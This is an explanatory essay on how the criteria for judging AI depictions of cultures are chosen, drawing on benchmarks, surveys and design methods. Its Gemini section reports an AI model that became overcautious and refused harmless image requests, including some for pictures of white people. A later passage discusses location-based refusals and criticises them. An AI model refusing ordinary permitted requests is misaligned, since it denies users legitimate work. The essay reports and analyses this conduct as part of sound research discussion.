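# How Public and Community Values Shape the Criteria for Evaluating Cultural Representation in AI

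## How AI depictions of a culture are judged

Cultural representation in AI is how an AI system's output, such as an image, a story or an answer to a question, depicts a group's people, objects, practices and way of life. Teachers, marketers and storytellers already use such output. People judge these depictions against criteria, which are stated features that a good depiction must have or lack. The criteria reflect the values of whoever chooses them. A developer may care most about whether a picture looks real and fits the request, while the people in the picture may want to know whether it shows their lives as they live them.

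AI depictions of a culture can do harm through error, stereotype or omission. An erroneous depiction gets a fact wrong, such as the shape of a drum. A stereotyped one repeats a fixed and often demeaning idea of the group. Omission is harder to spot because the viewer has to know what should have been there. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) note that an image generator may show a Hindu bride and groom exchanging vows but leave out the sacred fire or the priest. They collected 3,637 images of everyday scenes and ceremonies in ten countries from four image generators, and had three people from the relevant country rate each one. The images missed the raters' cultural expectations 44% of the time. Of those failures, 68% involved expectations stated in the prompt and 49% involved unstated ones, with some overlap.

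The same raters flagged stereotypes more often in images of Asian countries, especially Japan and Iran. These flags were only weakly related to an image's overall score, with a correlation of −0.21 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation). The correlation between the overall score and how well the image matched the prompt was 0.68. A set of images can therefore have a decent average score even if many of them contain stereotypes.

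Depictions may also affect how a group fares. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) cites a common belief in Kenya that educating young blind people matters little because they have few job prospects. Pictures of blind students in class and blind adults at work counter that belief, so their absence is a loss even when every picture shown is accurate. The paper does not measure how much pictures change people's prospects.

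### The guide cane

A guide cane is a light stick, usually white, that a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. Someone who asks an image generator for "a photo of a guide cane" may instead get a walking stick, which is made for leaning on, in brown wood with a curved handle.

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, documented this substitution in DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI. They wrote two prompts for each of ten objects that assist blind people and ten everyday objects, and generated four images per prompt. DALL-E 2 drew the right object in 74 of 80 images for the everyday objects and 18 of 80 for the assistive ones. It never produced a valid guide cane. The problem persists in newer models. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated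 Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tested five of them, and fewer than half of the guide-cane images met the criteria that blind participants had helped write.

Blind and low-vision participants in Johnson and colleagues' UK workshops found AI images misleading when they showed a wooden walking stick instead of a guide cane. They pointed out that a walking stick has a different function, material and handle, and that its users are mostly sighted. They were also disappointed that the images left out the material culture of blindness. By ordinary standards such an image is decent, since the wood grain and rubber tip can look photographic and the object is a cane of some kind, and a viewer who has never handled a guide cane could easily miss both the error and the omission.

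### The community and the public

In this field, a community is a set of people who share a cultural identity and related experience. Johnson and colleagues apply the term to blind people in the UK and to residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, since a shared culture can be based on disability, ethnicity, sexuality or profession as well as place. The public is the whole population, most of whom do not belong to the group shown in a given picture. Whether a person counts as community or public therefore depends on the picture. A sighted resident of Kerala belongs to the community when the picture shows a Kasavu saree, the state's white and gold garment, and to the public when it shows a guide cane.

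The public and community members have different stakes and different knowledge. The public is the main audience for most images and can tell whether a photograph looks real or a caption fits, but is poorly placed to judge whether a blind person could use the object shown. A random panel of the public will contain few guide-cane users, perhaps none, and enlarging it only makes the average more precise. Community members do not all hold the same views, either. Johnson and colleagues treated each participant as an expert on their own experience and did not claim that ten people could represent all blind people in Britain.

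### Three stages of measurement

"Culturally appropriate" is an abstract idea that nobody can measure directly from an image. Political scientists have long had the same problem with democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) proposed a framework that separates disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how well a scale captures it. For example, two scholars who dispute whether Mexico before 2000 deserved five points out of ten for democracy may disagree about the scale, or they may mean different things by "democracy". Improving the scale won't help if they disagree about the meaning.

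Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, brought a version of this framework to generative AI. It has three stages:

1. Systematization turns a vague idea into an explicit definition, down to the observable features that count. For a guide cane, the definition might require that a blind person could use the object and that nobody would confuse it with one used mainly by sighted people, which rules out wooden walking sticks.
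2. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument that can score outputs. The instrument may be a form for human raters or a set of instructions for an automated judge (an AI model that scores the outputs of AI models), together with a rule for combining the answers.
3. Application runs the instrument on a chosen set of outputs and yields the scores. The choice of outputs limits what the scores mean: images of canes on a plain background support no conclusion about canes in a crowded street.

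Wallach and colleagues show that the scheme also applies to text, using the example of measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. To systematize the idea, they choose the groups and then list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They count the instances of each pattern and add the counts to get the measurement. They then consider who should do the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, group members know the experience of being demeaned, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training.

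One reason to separate the stages is that it lets more people take part. Anyone who uses a guide cane can dispute a written definition but can do little with a scoring model's weights or an aggregation script, where the choices about meaning are hidden if no definition is written down. Wallach and colleagues imagine group members reading the list of demeaning patterns and noticing that it omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", an objection that requires no programming. In common practice, however, participants only rate outputs, after the criteria have been set.

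Skipping the definition also damages the measurement. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring method) for stereotyping in language models. According to Wallach and colleagues, both seem to go straight from a loose description of a stereotype to a test. Crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, which could contradict one another, about questions such as whether a true generalization counts as a stereotype.

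The stages are less separate in practice than on paper. People may return to the definition and revise it because of cost and feasibility, when engineers may be the only people involved. Taking part in the first stage gives a community a say in what the instrument should measure, but does not by itself give it control over later changes to its definition.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. Adcock and Collier limit the term to the fit between the scores and the stated definition, and treat the quality of the definition as a separate question. Wallach and colleagues also apply it to the definition itself. For example, a developer could define a guide cane as a long, thin stick that people carry when they walk, and build an instrument that applies this definition perfectly. The instrument would then accept every walking stick as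 a guide cane. In the narrower sense, it is a valid measure of a badly chosen concept, but in the broader sense it is invalid. Blind critics would have a good objection in either case, but the broader sense requires the evaluator to consider it when assessing validity.

There are several kinds of evidence for validity, and two matter most for cultural representation. The first is agreement with human judgments. The evaluator collects human judgments of outputs that were not used to build the instrument and checks whether the instrument's scores match them. The result depends on whose judgments the instrument is meant to stand in for. Close agreement with sighted raters is very weak evidence of agreement with blind ones. Human raters also disagree with one another, so no instrument can match all of them at once. In the ten-country study, Nayak and colleagues found that agreement on the overall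 mark among raters from the same country was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The other way to test the instrument is to examine what happens when people use it. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* does this by filtering images with a scoring model before they reach a user, then counting how many of the remaining images the community rated good and how many it rated bad. Wallach and colleagues consider a broader range of effects. A detector of demeaning text could block disabled people who ask a chatbot for advice on writing about their own lives. Choosing some groups for protection makes others a lower priority. Small errors can also have large effects in use. If a measure scores a wooden walking stick slightly above a guide cane, and an image service shows customers only the top-scoring picture, everyone who asks for a guide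 cane gets a walking stick.

### The usual automatic measures

Developers compare models over thousands of outputs, and for this they mostly use general-purpose automatic measures.

CLIPScore is among the best known. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions written for photographs, and developers now also use it to grade images generated from prompts. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, a vector *v*, and a text into another vector *c*, and its training pushes the vectors of matching pairs to point in the same direction. The score is

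CLIPScore(*c*, *v*) = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. In practice the cosine ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. An image with a cosine of 0.30 thus scores 0.75.

CLIPScore rewards images that resemble the pictures web users caption with similar words. It works well for common objects. When Hessel and colleagues swapped one noun in a correct caption, say "motorcycle" for "bicycle", CLIPScore still ranked the true caption higher 87% of the time. It is less reliable for objects such as guide canes, because CLIP, the model it uses, recognizes them less well. Massiceti and colleagues found that captions in three large web datasets mention objects that assist blind people about 16 times less often than everyday objects. They then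 asked 25 versions of CLIP to pick an object's name from 20 candidates. Accuracy was 59% for everyday objects and 37% for objects that only blind people use. Larger training sets raised both figures but left the gap roughly the same. Adding an object's color to its name raised the average CLIP score, while adding its material lowered it slightly, although blind people often describe things by touch. DALL-E 2 learned to draw from CLIP's image vectors, so a developer who checked its canes with CLIPScore would have been using a measure with much the same weakness with these objects as the generator.

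A second family of measures consists of models trained on general human preferences. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, built one from 1.17 million comparisons, in each of which people had chosen between two images for the same prompt. The model gives each image a score *r*, and in the basic form of the method the predicted chance that people prefer image 1 to image 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

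so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. HPSv3 refines this by predicting a range for each score instead of a single number, which lets the model express doubt.

The selection of raters and data shows what such a model learns to reward. Except for comparisons taken from users of the image generator Midjourney, Ma and colleagues used only raters who matched professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair on beauty, fit with the prompt and overall coherence, and only pairs with very high agreement were used for training. These steps are sensible for measuring shared taste reliably, but they work against knowledge that only a few raters have. If two of nineteen raters recognized the walking stick as the wrong object, the pair would probably be excluded for lack of agreement, and if none did, it could be used for training with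 the walking stick image marked as the better one.

A third approach is to collect real photographs of a thing and compute how closely the generated images resemble them. Good reference photographs can supply knowledge that web captions lack. In another of Massiceti and colleagues' experiments, CLIP was given five example photographs of each object instead of its name. The accuracy gap between assistive objects, such as the guide cane, and everyday objects shrank from 17 points to 2 in simple scenes, but only from 25 to 15 in cluttered ones. The scores also depend on who chooses the photographs, because a legitimate variant missing from the collection is marked down. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, object more generally that such scores presume a single right answer, and so capture visible facts better than social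 meaning.

Measures that count apparent skin tone or gender apply to a batch of images rather than a single one. A classifier labels the people in, say, a hundred pictures of doctors, and the batch scores higher when the labels are more evenly spread. This can expose a generator that draws nearly every doctor as a man, but it doesn't assess objects, such as a cane lying on a table. Qadri and colleagues add that skin tone is not a salient way to tell groups apart in many cultures, so a batch may score well on diversity without reflecting the distinctions that local people care about.

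Cultural knowledge quizzes test how well language models recall facts, using questions with fixed answers, such as what a festival celebrates or which tool a blind pedestrian carries. The score is the share answered correctly. A high score does not guarantee a good story or picture, because a model can correctly state that guide canes are white and still draw a brown one. The model's knowledge may also be too general to help. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o what a proper image of a guide cane should show, its criteria included "a long, slender stick", which also describes a walking stick.

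Studies that compare automatic measures with human judgments have mostly found the measures weak on culture. In *Culture in Action* (2025), which covers images of social activities, measures of how well an image matches its text correlated below 0.15 with human ratings of cultural faithfulness. Two multimodal models that answered the same questions as the human raters reached 0.10 and 0.20. The paper's own measure, which also penalizes exaggerated and invented content, reached 0.42 and 0.47. Purpose-built evaluators can do better. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one that picked the right image in 83% of 3,323 difficult pairs drawn from CulturalFrames, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 50% expected by chance. The judgments behind those pairs came from raters whom Nayak and colleagues had selected by country. A rater's country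 is a reasonable indication that they know its weddings and greetings, but a poor test of whether they know about guide canes.

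## Compare what developers measure with what the public wants

Developers, the researchers who write benchmarks, and the experts they hire usually choose the criteria for judging an AI model. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that gathers public views on AI, points out that this leaves decisions about cultural pluralism and language diversity to a small share of the people those decisions affect. According to van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, AI researchers typically lack training in anthropology or expertise in particular regions. One remedy is to hire people who know the culture, which OpenAI has tried on a large scale in India.

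### IndQA

IndQA is a benchmark that tests how well language models answer questions about Indian culture and everyday life. Its 2,278 questions cover ten subjects, such as food, law and religion. They are written in 12 languages, one of them Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed the questions, including journalists, linguists, artists and scholars. Among them were a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who studies the temples of Odisha.

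An expert began by writing a hard question that called for reasoning. OpenAI put the question to its strongest models of the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5) and kept it only if most of them failed to give an acceptable answer. The expert also supplied an ideal answer and a list of criteria for that one question, with more points for the more important criteria. Other experts then reviewed the material. When a model takes the test, an automated judge decides which criteria its answer meets. If criterion *i* carries *wᵢ* points, and *mᵢ* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, then

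score = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Suppose a question about a harvest festival has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. An answer that meets the first and the last scores 7 out of 10.

IndQA's procedure is better than translating an English quiz because people from the culture wrote the criteria in their own languages, rather than only rating finished outputs. A high IndQA score means that a model's answers contain most of what Indian experts look for on difficult questions. That is useful to know, but it is a narrower achievement than representing Indian culture well.

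Experts drafted the questions for IndQA, and OpenAI kept only those that its own models got wrong. If the models had answered nine in ten of the drafts well, IndQA's questions would all come from the remaining tenth, and a score of 35% would not show how often an ordinary user in India gets a good answer. The filter also complicates comparisons between companies, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could put its own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI also says that the questions differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Odia does not show that a model is better at Tamil. It plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models.

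Another reason is where the questions come from. A scholar of temples knows what a good answer about temples contains, but most people in Odisha probably ask a chatbot about other things. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) started from users' needs to build a benchmark of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Five civil-society organizations advised them on what people ask about, and fifteen paid data workers, all regular chatbot users, wrote questions from their own experience and rated the answers. Neither these workers, aged 19 to 36, nor the 261 experts are a representative sample of India. But the workers chose questions because somebody might need the answer, while OpenAI selected for difficulty.

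Like the quizzes with fixed answers, IndQA does not test a model's stories or pictures. OpenAI describes its experts by profession and achievement, so readers cannot tell how many of them are poor, rural or disabled.

### The case for fixed, automatic tests

Developers have good reasons to prefer measures that are repeatable, cheap and comparable across models. Each new version of a model improves some things and may worsen others, often by small amounts. Suppose one version of an image generator draws an acceptable guide cane 40% of the time and the next version 44%. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large with 200 images from each version, but almost never with 5,000. People or software must then score all 10,000 images in the same way. If a new panel of raters judges the second batch, the four-point gap may come from the change of raters rather than the model.

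Human ratings are also slow, which may matter more than their cost. A developer who tests 20 versions of a model on all of IndQA has 45,560 answers to grade. Hamna and colleagues paid their data workers 20 rupees per evaluation, so one rating per answer would cost about 900,000 rupees, or roughly $10,000. Experts would charge more, but a large company could pay them. It can't easily hire a panel in twelve languages that is ready whenever an engineer wants to try a change, and even that panel would cover only India.

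Fixed tests help outsiders too. If a company publishes its test, critics can run it on the company's models and its competitors', and check whether promised improvements are real. A community that has persuaded a developer to stop depicting guide canes as walking sticks needs a test that anyone can repeat on the next model, because otherwise the error may return unnoticed. A new panel each year is a poor substitute when raters from a single country agree as weakly as they did in Nayak and colleagues' study. Hamna and colleagues, who want communities to have far more say, accept that controlled tests are valuable for measuring technical ability and comparing models, and they use automated judges themselves.

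Consistent scores can still be inaccurate. Hamna and colleagues found that automated judges gave extremely stable scores that clustered in a narrow range. Human raters used more of the scale and responded more to nuances of language, missing information and subtle differences of fact. When a judge gives nearly every answer the same score, its scores are almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

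Developers can run a fixed test often and consistently whoever decides what it measures, so these advantages are no reason for developers to make that decision themselves. Once blind people have written down what a picture of a guide cane must show, a developer can apply their criteria to 10,000 images as mechanically as any other criteria. Writing the criteria takes time, but the developer doesn't need to repeat the work for every version of the model.

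### Practitioners and the public

Who writes the criteria would matter less if developers and the public wanted the same things. Several surveys have compared the two groups, but they cover AI in general, so they offer only indirect evidence about how AI should depict a culture.

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked participants to pick the five most important of twelve values. After attention checks, they kept 516 of 743 people in a sample matched to the US census, 607 of 755 crowdworkers and 140 of 175 AI practitioners. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. These results seem to contradict the complaint that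 engineers care only about performance. They also bear on representation, because the survey defined a fair system partly as one that does not reinforce stereotypes.

Practitioners also rated most values as less important than the public did when Jakesch and colleagues described particular uses of AI, such as a bank's system for screening loan applicants. Women and Black respondents gave higher ratings on average. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the public sample, and Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this difference in makeup accounts for about 15% of the gap. Liberals valued fairness in particular more highly, and they were twice as common among the practitioners as in the public sample. People who reported experiences of discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than others did, so it is risky to infer what members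 of a group want from the group's history.

Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the profession. The crowdworkers' priorities were close to the public's, so they may be an acceptable and inexpensive stand-in for the public on broad questions of value. But having similar priorities doesn't show that they know specific details, such as what a guide cane looks like.

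The gap is wider in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a more recent survey, conducted in 2025, of 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public. Eighty-three percent of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Thirty-one percent of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material without the owners' consent. Consent applies to culture because image generators learn from pictures that somebody made. A weaver in Kerala could want AI to draw the Kasavu saree correctly and still object to a company training on her photographs, an objection that measures of outputs alone would not capture.

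Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI, so the exact percentages describe only the people who answered. The gap between 31% and 4% is large enough that its direction is probably right, especially as other surveys also find practitioners more favorable to AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found American experts far more positive about AI than the public, although both groups wanted more personal control over it and worried about lax government oversight.

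Two groups can also agree on which things are better than others but disagree on how good they are. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The two groups' average ratings of the topics had a correlation of 0.855, so the topics experts liked best were mostly the ones the public liked best. But the experts' overall average was −4, while the public's was −20. For self-driving cars, the averages were +50 and +4. Experts were more negative than the public, however, about AI that knows everything about them (−63 and −47).

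The experts also gave risk less weight than the public did. Perceived benefit influenced the experts' overall view of AI about three times as much as perceived risk did, and the public's about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through their own networks and published email addresses, and most of the experts worked in Germany, so this study also relies on a convenience sample for its experts.

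Evaluators often validate cultural measures by correlation with human ratings, but correlation can be high when ratings agree in order and differ in level. For example, blind and sighted raters might rank ten images of guide canes in the same order, but the blind raters might accept only the top two while the sighted raters accept the top eight. The rankings correlate perfectly, yet the groups disagree about six of the ten images. An image service has to decide which images to show, so it needs to know which ones each group finds acceptable.

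### Polls on AI and people's own cultures

Few polls ask people directly how AI should treat their culture. In the largest, van Liemt and colleagues at Google surveyed 5,629 adults online in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. They asked whether any aspects of the respondent's culture should never appear in generative AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. It was 41% in Italy and 42% in the United Arab Emirates, which each had more than 500 respondents.

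The paper describes this as "a significant global consensus", but the figures show that respondents in each country were divided. "Yes" did not reach a majority in any country, and it outnumbered "no" only in Cameroon, Italy, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Between 21% and 36% of each country's respondents were unsure. Still, the minority who answered "yes" is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and the usual measures do not account for their view. CLIPScore rewards a picture of a sacred rite for matching the prompt, whether or not anyone should have made it. On IndQA, a model that declines to answer loses every point for content that the ideal answer should include. Van Liemt and colleagues report that their respondents considered an inaccurate result more harmful than no result.

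Those who answered yes could explain their answer, and religion was the most common theme. A Nigerian respondent named prayers and a Cameroonian named ancestral libations. Others wanted conditions more than a ban. A Brazilian objected to commercial images of samba and Carnival that strip them of their context, and an Indian objected to stereotypes of India. A criterion that barred all pictures of Carnival would go beyond the Brazilian's objection.

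Van Liemt and colleagues propose that models refuse some requests more readily depending on where the user is. This would impose one answer on countries where people disagree, and it relies on the wrong location. When a user in Berlin asks for a picture of a Nigerian prayer, the people with a stake in it are in Nigeria. Even the respondents' own countries did not always indicate their cultures. One person in the Emirates wanted AI to keep away from the Pyramids and other Egyptian monuments.

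The survey also shows how totals from a large sample can hide a small community's concerns. Respondents chose the three social identities that mattered most to them when they thought about culture. Religion or tradition came first with 48%, and disability came near the bottom with 1%. A developer who set priorities by these totals would overlook the guide cane. But of the 75 people who chose disability, 65% also considered it a sensitive subject for AI to depict, almost the same share as for religion or tradition. The totals reflect how many people belong to a group or identify with it, but they are a poor measure of how much a bad depiction matters to those people.

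The sample also has weaknesses. Online surveys over-represent people who are comfortable with technology. The paper's age breakdown lists no Nigerian respondents over 34, although the paper calls its sample nationally representative.

Other polls add less to what is known about public views on culture in AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on responses from more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, but its published findings concern trust, work and companionship, not whether AI should reflect local culture. *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), from the language model developer Cohere, does cover culture. It found that 38% of respondents gave AI less than 5 out of 10 for understanding their culture, and 63% thought it had violated their cultural norms at least once. However, there were only 81 respondents, all volunteers and half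 of them in technology or engineering, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider public.

In one example that Cohere collected, a respondent asked in Kajkavian, a variety of Croatian spoken around Zagreb, whether the number eleven tram was running, and could not get an answer. Questions in English about a Toronto subway line got answers even when they used the line's local nicknames. The tram question requires no scholarship, and an expert asked to write difficult questions about Croatian culture would be unlikely to think of it.

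### Raters inside and outside a region

The best evidence about depictions themselves comes from an experiment by Meta. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 65,000 judgments from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, with 15 to 25 raters in each region. The images showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs taken in the three regions, and others came from two image generators. In one task, a rater from each region looked at an image and marked every region where similar objects, and similar backgrounds, could be found.

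Raters from a region were more likely than outsiders to recognize real photographs of it as representative. Many of these photographs were plain, such as a bag with no regional pattern. Outsiders looked for something distinctive and more readily accepted generated images with crude cooking pots for Southeast Asia, meat and potatoes for Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa. When Hall and colleagues asked raters how they had decided, one in Southeast Asia said they looked for "classy or elegant" places as a sign of Europe, and one in Europe mentioned undeveloped houses as a sign of Africa.

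CLIPScore, a widely used automatic measure, showed the same tendency as the outsiders. Hall and colleagues used it to compare each image with the name of a region. Scores were up to five points higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were full of stereotypes, than for real photographs or generated images of Europe. A developer who used CLIPScore to choose the most "African" picture of a house would tend to pick an exaggerated one, and a panel of Europeans might well approve the choice.

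Raters from outside a region were sometimes more lenient about whether a generated picture showed the right object. They accepted some pictures as storefronts in Southeast Asia or cooking pots in Africa when raters from the region did not think the pictures showed a storefront or a pot. The same thing happened with the guide cane, but storefronts and cooking pots are objects that everyone has seen.

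The finding about stereotypes is less firm than the one about real photographs. Across all the generated images, insiders' and outsiders' ratings did not differ consistently, and the contrast appears mainly in the examples that Hall and colleagues examined. The regions are also very large, so a rater in Nairobi counts as an insider for "Africa" but may know little about kitchens in Dakar. Raters disagreed even about real cooking pots photographed in their own region. Hall and colleagues recommend asking both insiders and outsiders, because an image that outsiders find typical and insiders do not is likely to contain a stereotype. On that approach, outsiders' ratings serve as a warning and should not be averaged with insiders' ratings.

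### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, then withdrew the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gemini also apparently refused some requests for pictures of white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

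Prabhakar Raghavan, then Google's senior vice president in charge of search and other products, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He named two causes. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

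The criterion behind the tuning was reasonable for the football players. It addresses the tendency of image generators to draw one kind of person by default, but it did not specify when it applied. "Show a range of people unless the request names a group or a historical setting" would have been a better criterion. It would still not be easy to apply, because a request for a Viking does not mention ethnicity and the model has to infer a time and place from the word. A batch of images can also score well for variety even if every image is historically wrong.

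The general public could see this mistake without specialist knowledge. A sighted person may overlook a wrong guide cane, but almost anybody can recognize that a German soldier of 1943 is unlikely to have been Black. Raghavan does not describe how Google tested the feature before release or who chose the criterion, so the case can't show that consulting a particular community would have prevented the failure. A varied set of historical requests and a few ordinary reviewers might have been enough to catch the problem.

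### Knowledge, preferences and the right to decide

People may disagree over criteria because they know different things, want different things, or differ about who has the right to decide. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others.

A difference in knowledge should shrink when people share the facts. A sighted rater who accepts a wooden walking stick as a guide cane may reject it after a minute's explanation. Outsiders who think of African houses as undeveloped might change their ratings after seeing a few hundred ordinary photographs of Lagos. Developers can address this kind of difference by hiring experts, as OpenAI did, or by training their raters.

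A difference in preferences remains after the explanation. Hall and colleagues' raters tended to find new, colorful and pristine objects more appealing than rusty cars and dull pots, though they already knew that rusty cars exist. A company that asks people which picture they prefer will therefore tend to get pictures of shiny cars, whatever the local streets look like. Local knowledge can't settle whether a community would rather see its streets as they are or at their best.

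Lack of knowledge may not explain all of the public's objections to AI. Loakman and Lin recommend that the public become better informed about the technology and that practitioners engage more with people outside the industry. Better information might well narrow the gap in views about AI's effects on society. It seems less likely to change the mind of someone who believes that artists should control the use of their work, since that person can learn exactly how training works and still want the company to ask artists for permission. Van Liemt and colleagues found that inaccurate information was the main worry about cultural depictions both among people who knew generative AI well and among those who had barely heard of it, which is some evidence that the worry doesn't come from unfamiliarity.

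The right to decide on the criteria is a separate matter. Even if a developer hired experts and arrived at the same criteria a community would have written, the community could still object that nobody had asked it. Many people doubt that AI design takes everyone into account. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that Americans and AI experts saw the views of men and White adults as relatively well represented in AI design, and those of other groups less so. Only 18% of the public and 27% of the experts thought Black adults' perspectives were well represented, and the figures for Hispanic adults were 17% and 25%, as TheHub.news reported from the same survey. Too few Black and Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their answers separately, and Pew attributes the small numbers to the makeup of the field.

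In the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Someone may be satisfied with a chatbot's answers and still not want its maker to decide what counts as a good portrayal of their family's religion.

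## Decide who sets the criteria

At present, the developer usually chooses who writes the criteria. Two design traditions can help with this choice. Value-sensitive design is a method for finding out whom a technology affects, what those people value, and how to build those values into technical choices. Participatory design gives the people affected a share in the decisions.

### Value-sensitive design

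Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value as whatever matters to people in their lives, especially on moral grounds. They ask a design team to carry out three kinds of investigation and use each to revise the others. In conceptual investigations, the team works out whom the technology affects, which values it touches and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, the team studies those people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In technical investigations, the team examines how an existing technology helps or hinders a value, or designs a new one to support it.

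In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning illustrate the method with cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognize a returning visitor. The project team first defined informed consent. Under this definition, the user must receive information about likely harms and benefits, understand it, act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and have a clear chance to accept or refuse. The team then compared the main browsers of 1995 to 1999 with this definition. Even in 1999, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. The team redesigned the Mozilla browser to show cookies as they arrived. After trials of the redesign, they added another condition, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests start answering them without thinking.

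The same steps would work for an image generator. The conceptual part would include listing the people affected by pictures of blindness and defining a good picture of a guide cane. The empirical part would be interviews or workshops with those people. The technical part might start from Massiceti and colleagues' finding that web captions rarely mention objects that assist blind people, and then move on to changing the training data.

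Teams that use value-sensitive design consider people beyond their customers. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected without doing either, as patients are by hospital records software they never touch. If a charity's designer uses an image generator to make a poster of a blind commuter, the designer and the people who see the poster are direct stakeholders. A blind woman who later applies for a job with one of them is an indirect stakeholder. She may never have used an image generator, but the employer's idea of what blind people can do may come partly from pictures like that one.

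One of Friedman and colleagues' projects suggests why users are poor stand-ins for the people shown. Researchers installed a large screen in an office and used it to show workers live video of people crossing the plaza outside, who didn't know they were on camera. The researchers surveyed 750 of the passers-by and interviewed another 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the video went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. The researchers also asked people who had worked beside the screen some of the same questions. Men who had been on camera expressed concern more often than men who had only watched, while women's answers did not differ between the two groups. If the researchers had asked only the watchers, they would have underestimated the men's objections.

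The parallel with generated images is inexact because the camera showed actual people, who could have agreed or refused. A generated picture usually shows nobody in particular, so no individual can consent on behalf of the group it depicts.

Almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder in a technology as widely used as an image generator. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the technology affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Guide-cane users belong to the first category and the public to the second, so a developer has reason to consult both, on different matters. In a 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues add that a team should explain why it included each group and left others out. This would be useful in AI evaluation, where readers can rarely tell whether a developer decided against consulting blind people or never considered them.

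The people a team consults will often want different things. Friedman and colleagues call these conflicts value tensions, and describe how the makers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city grows, dealt with them. The makers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and held regular design reviews to keep their personal sympathy for the environment from affecting the program. Residents and planners wanted anything from walkable streets to room for business. The makers let users choose from a long list of indicators, such as farmland lost or the share of trips by car, rather than ranking these wishes themselves. An evaluator of images could likewise report accuracy, dignity and variety separately, and let whoever uses the scores decide how to weight them.

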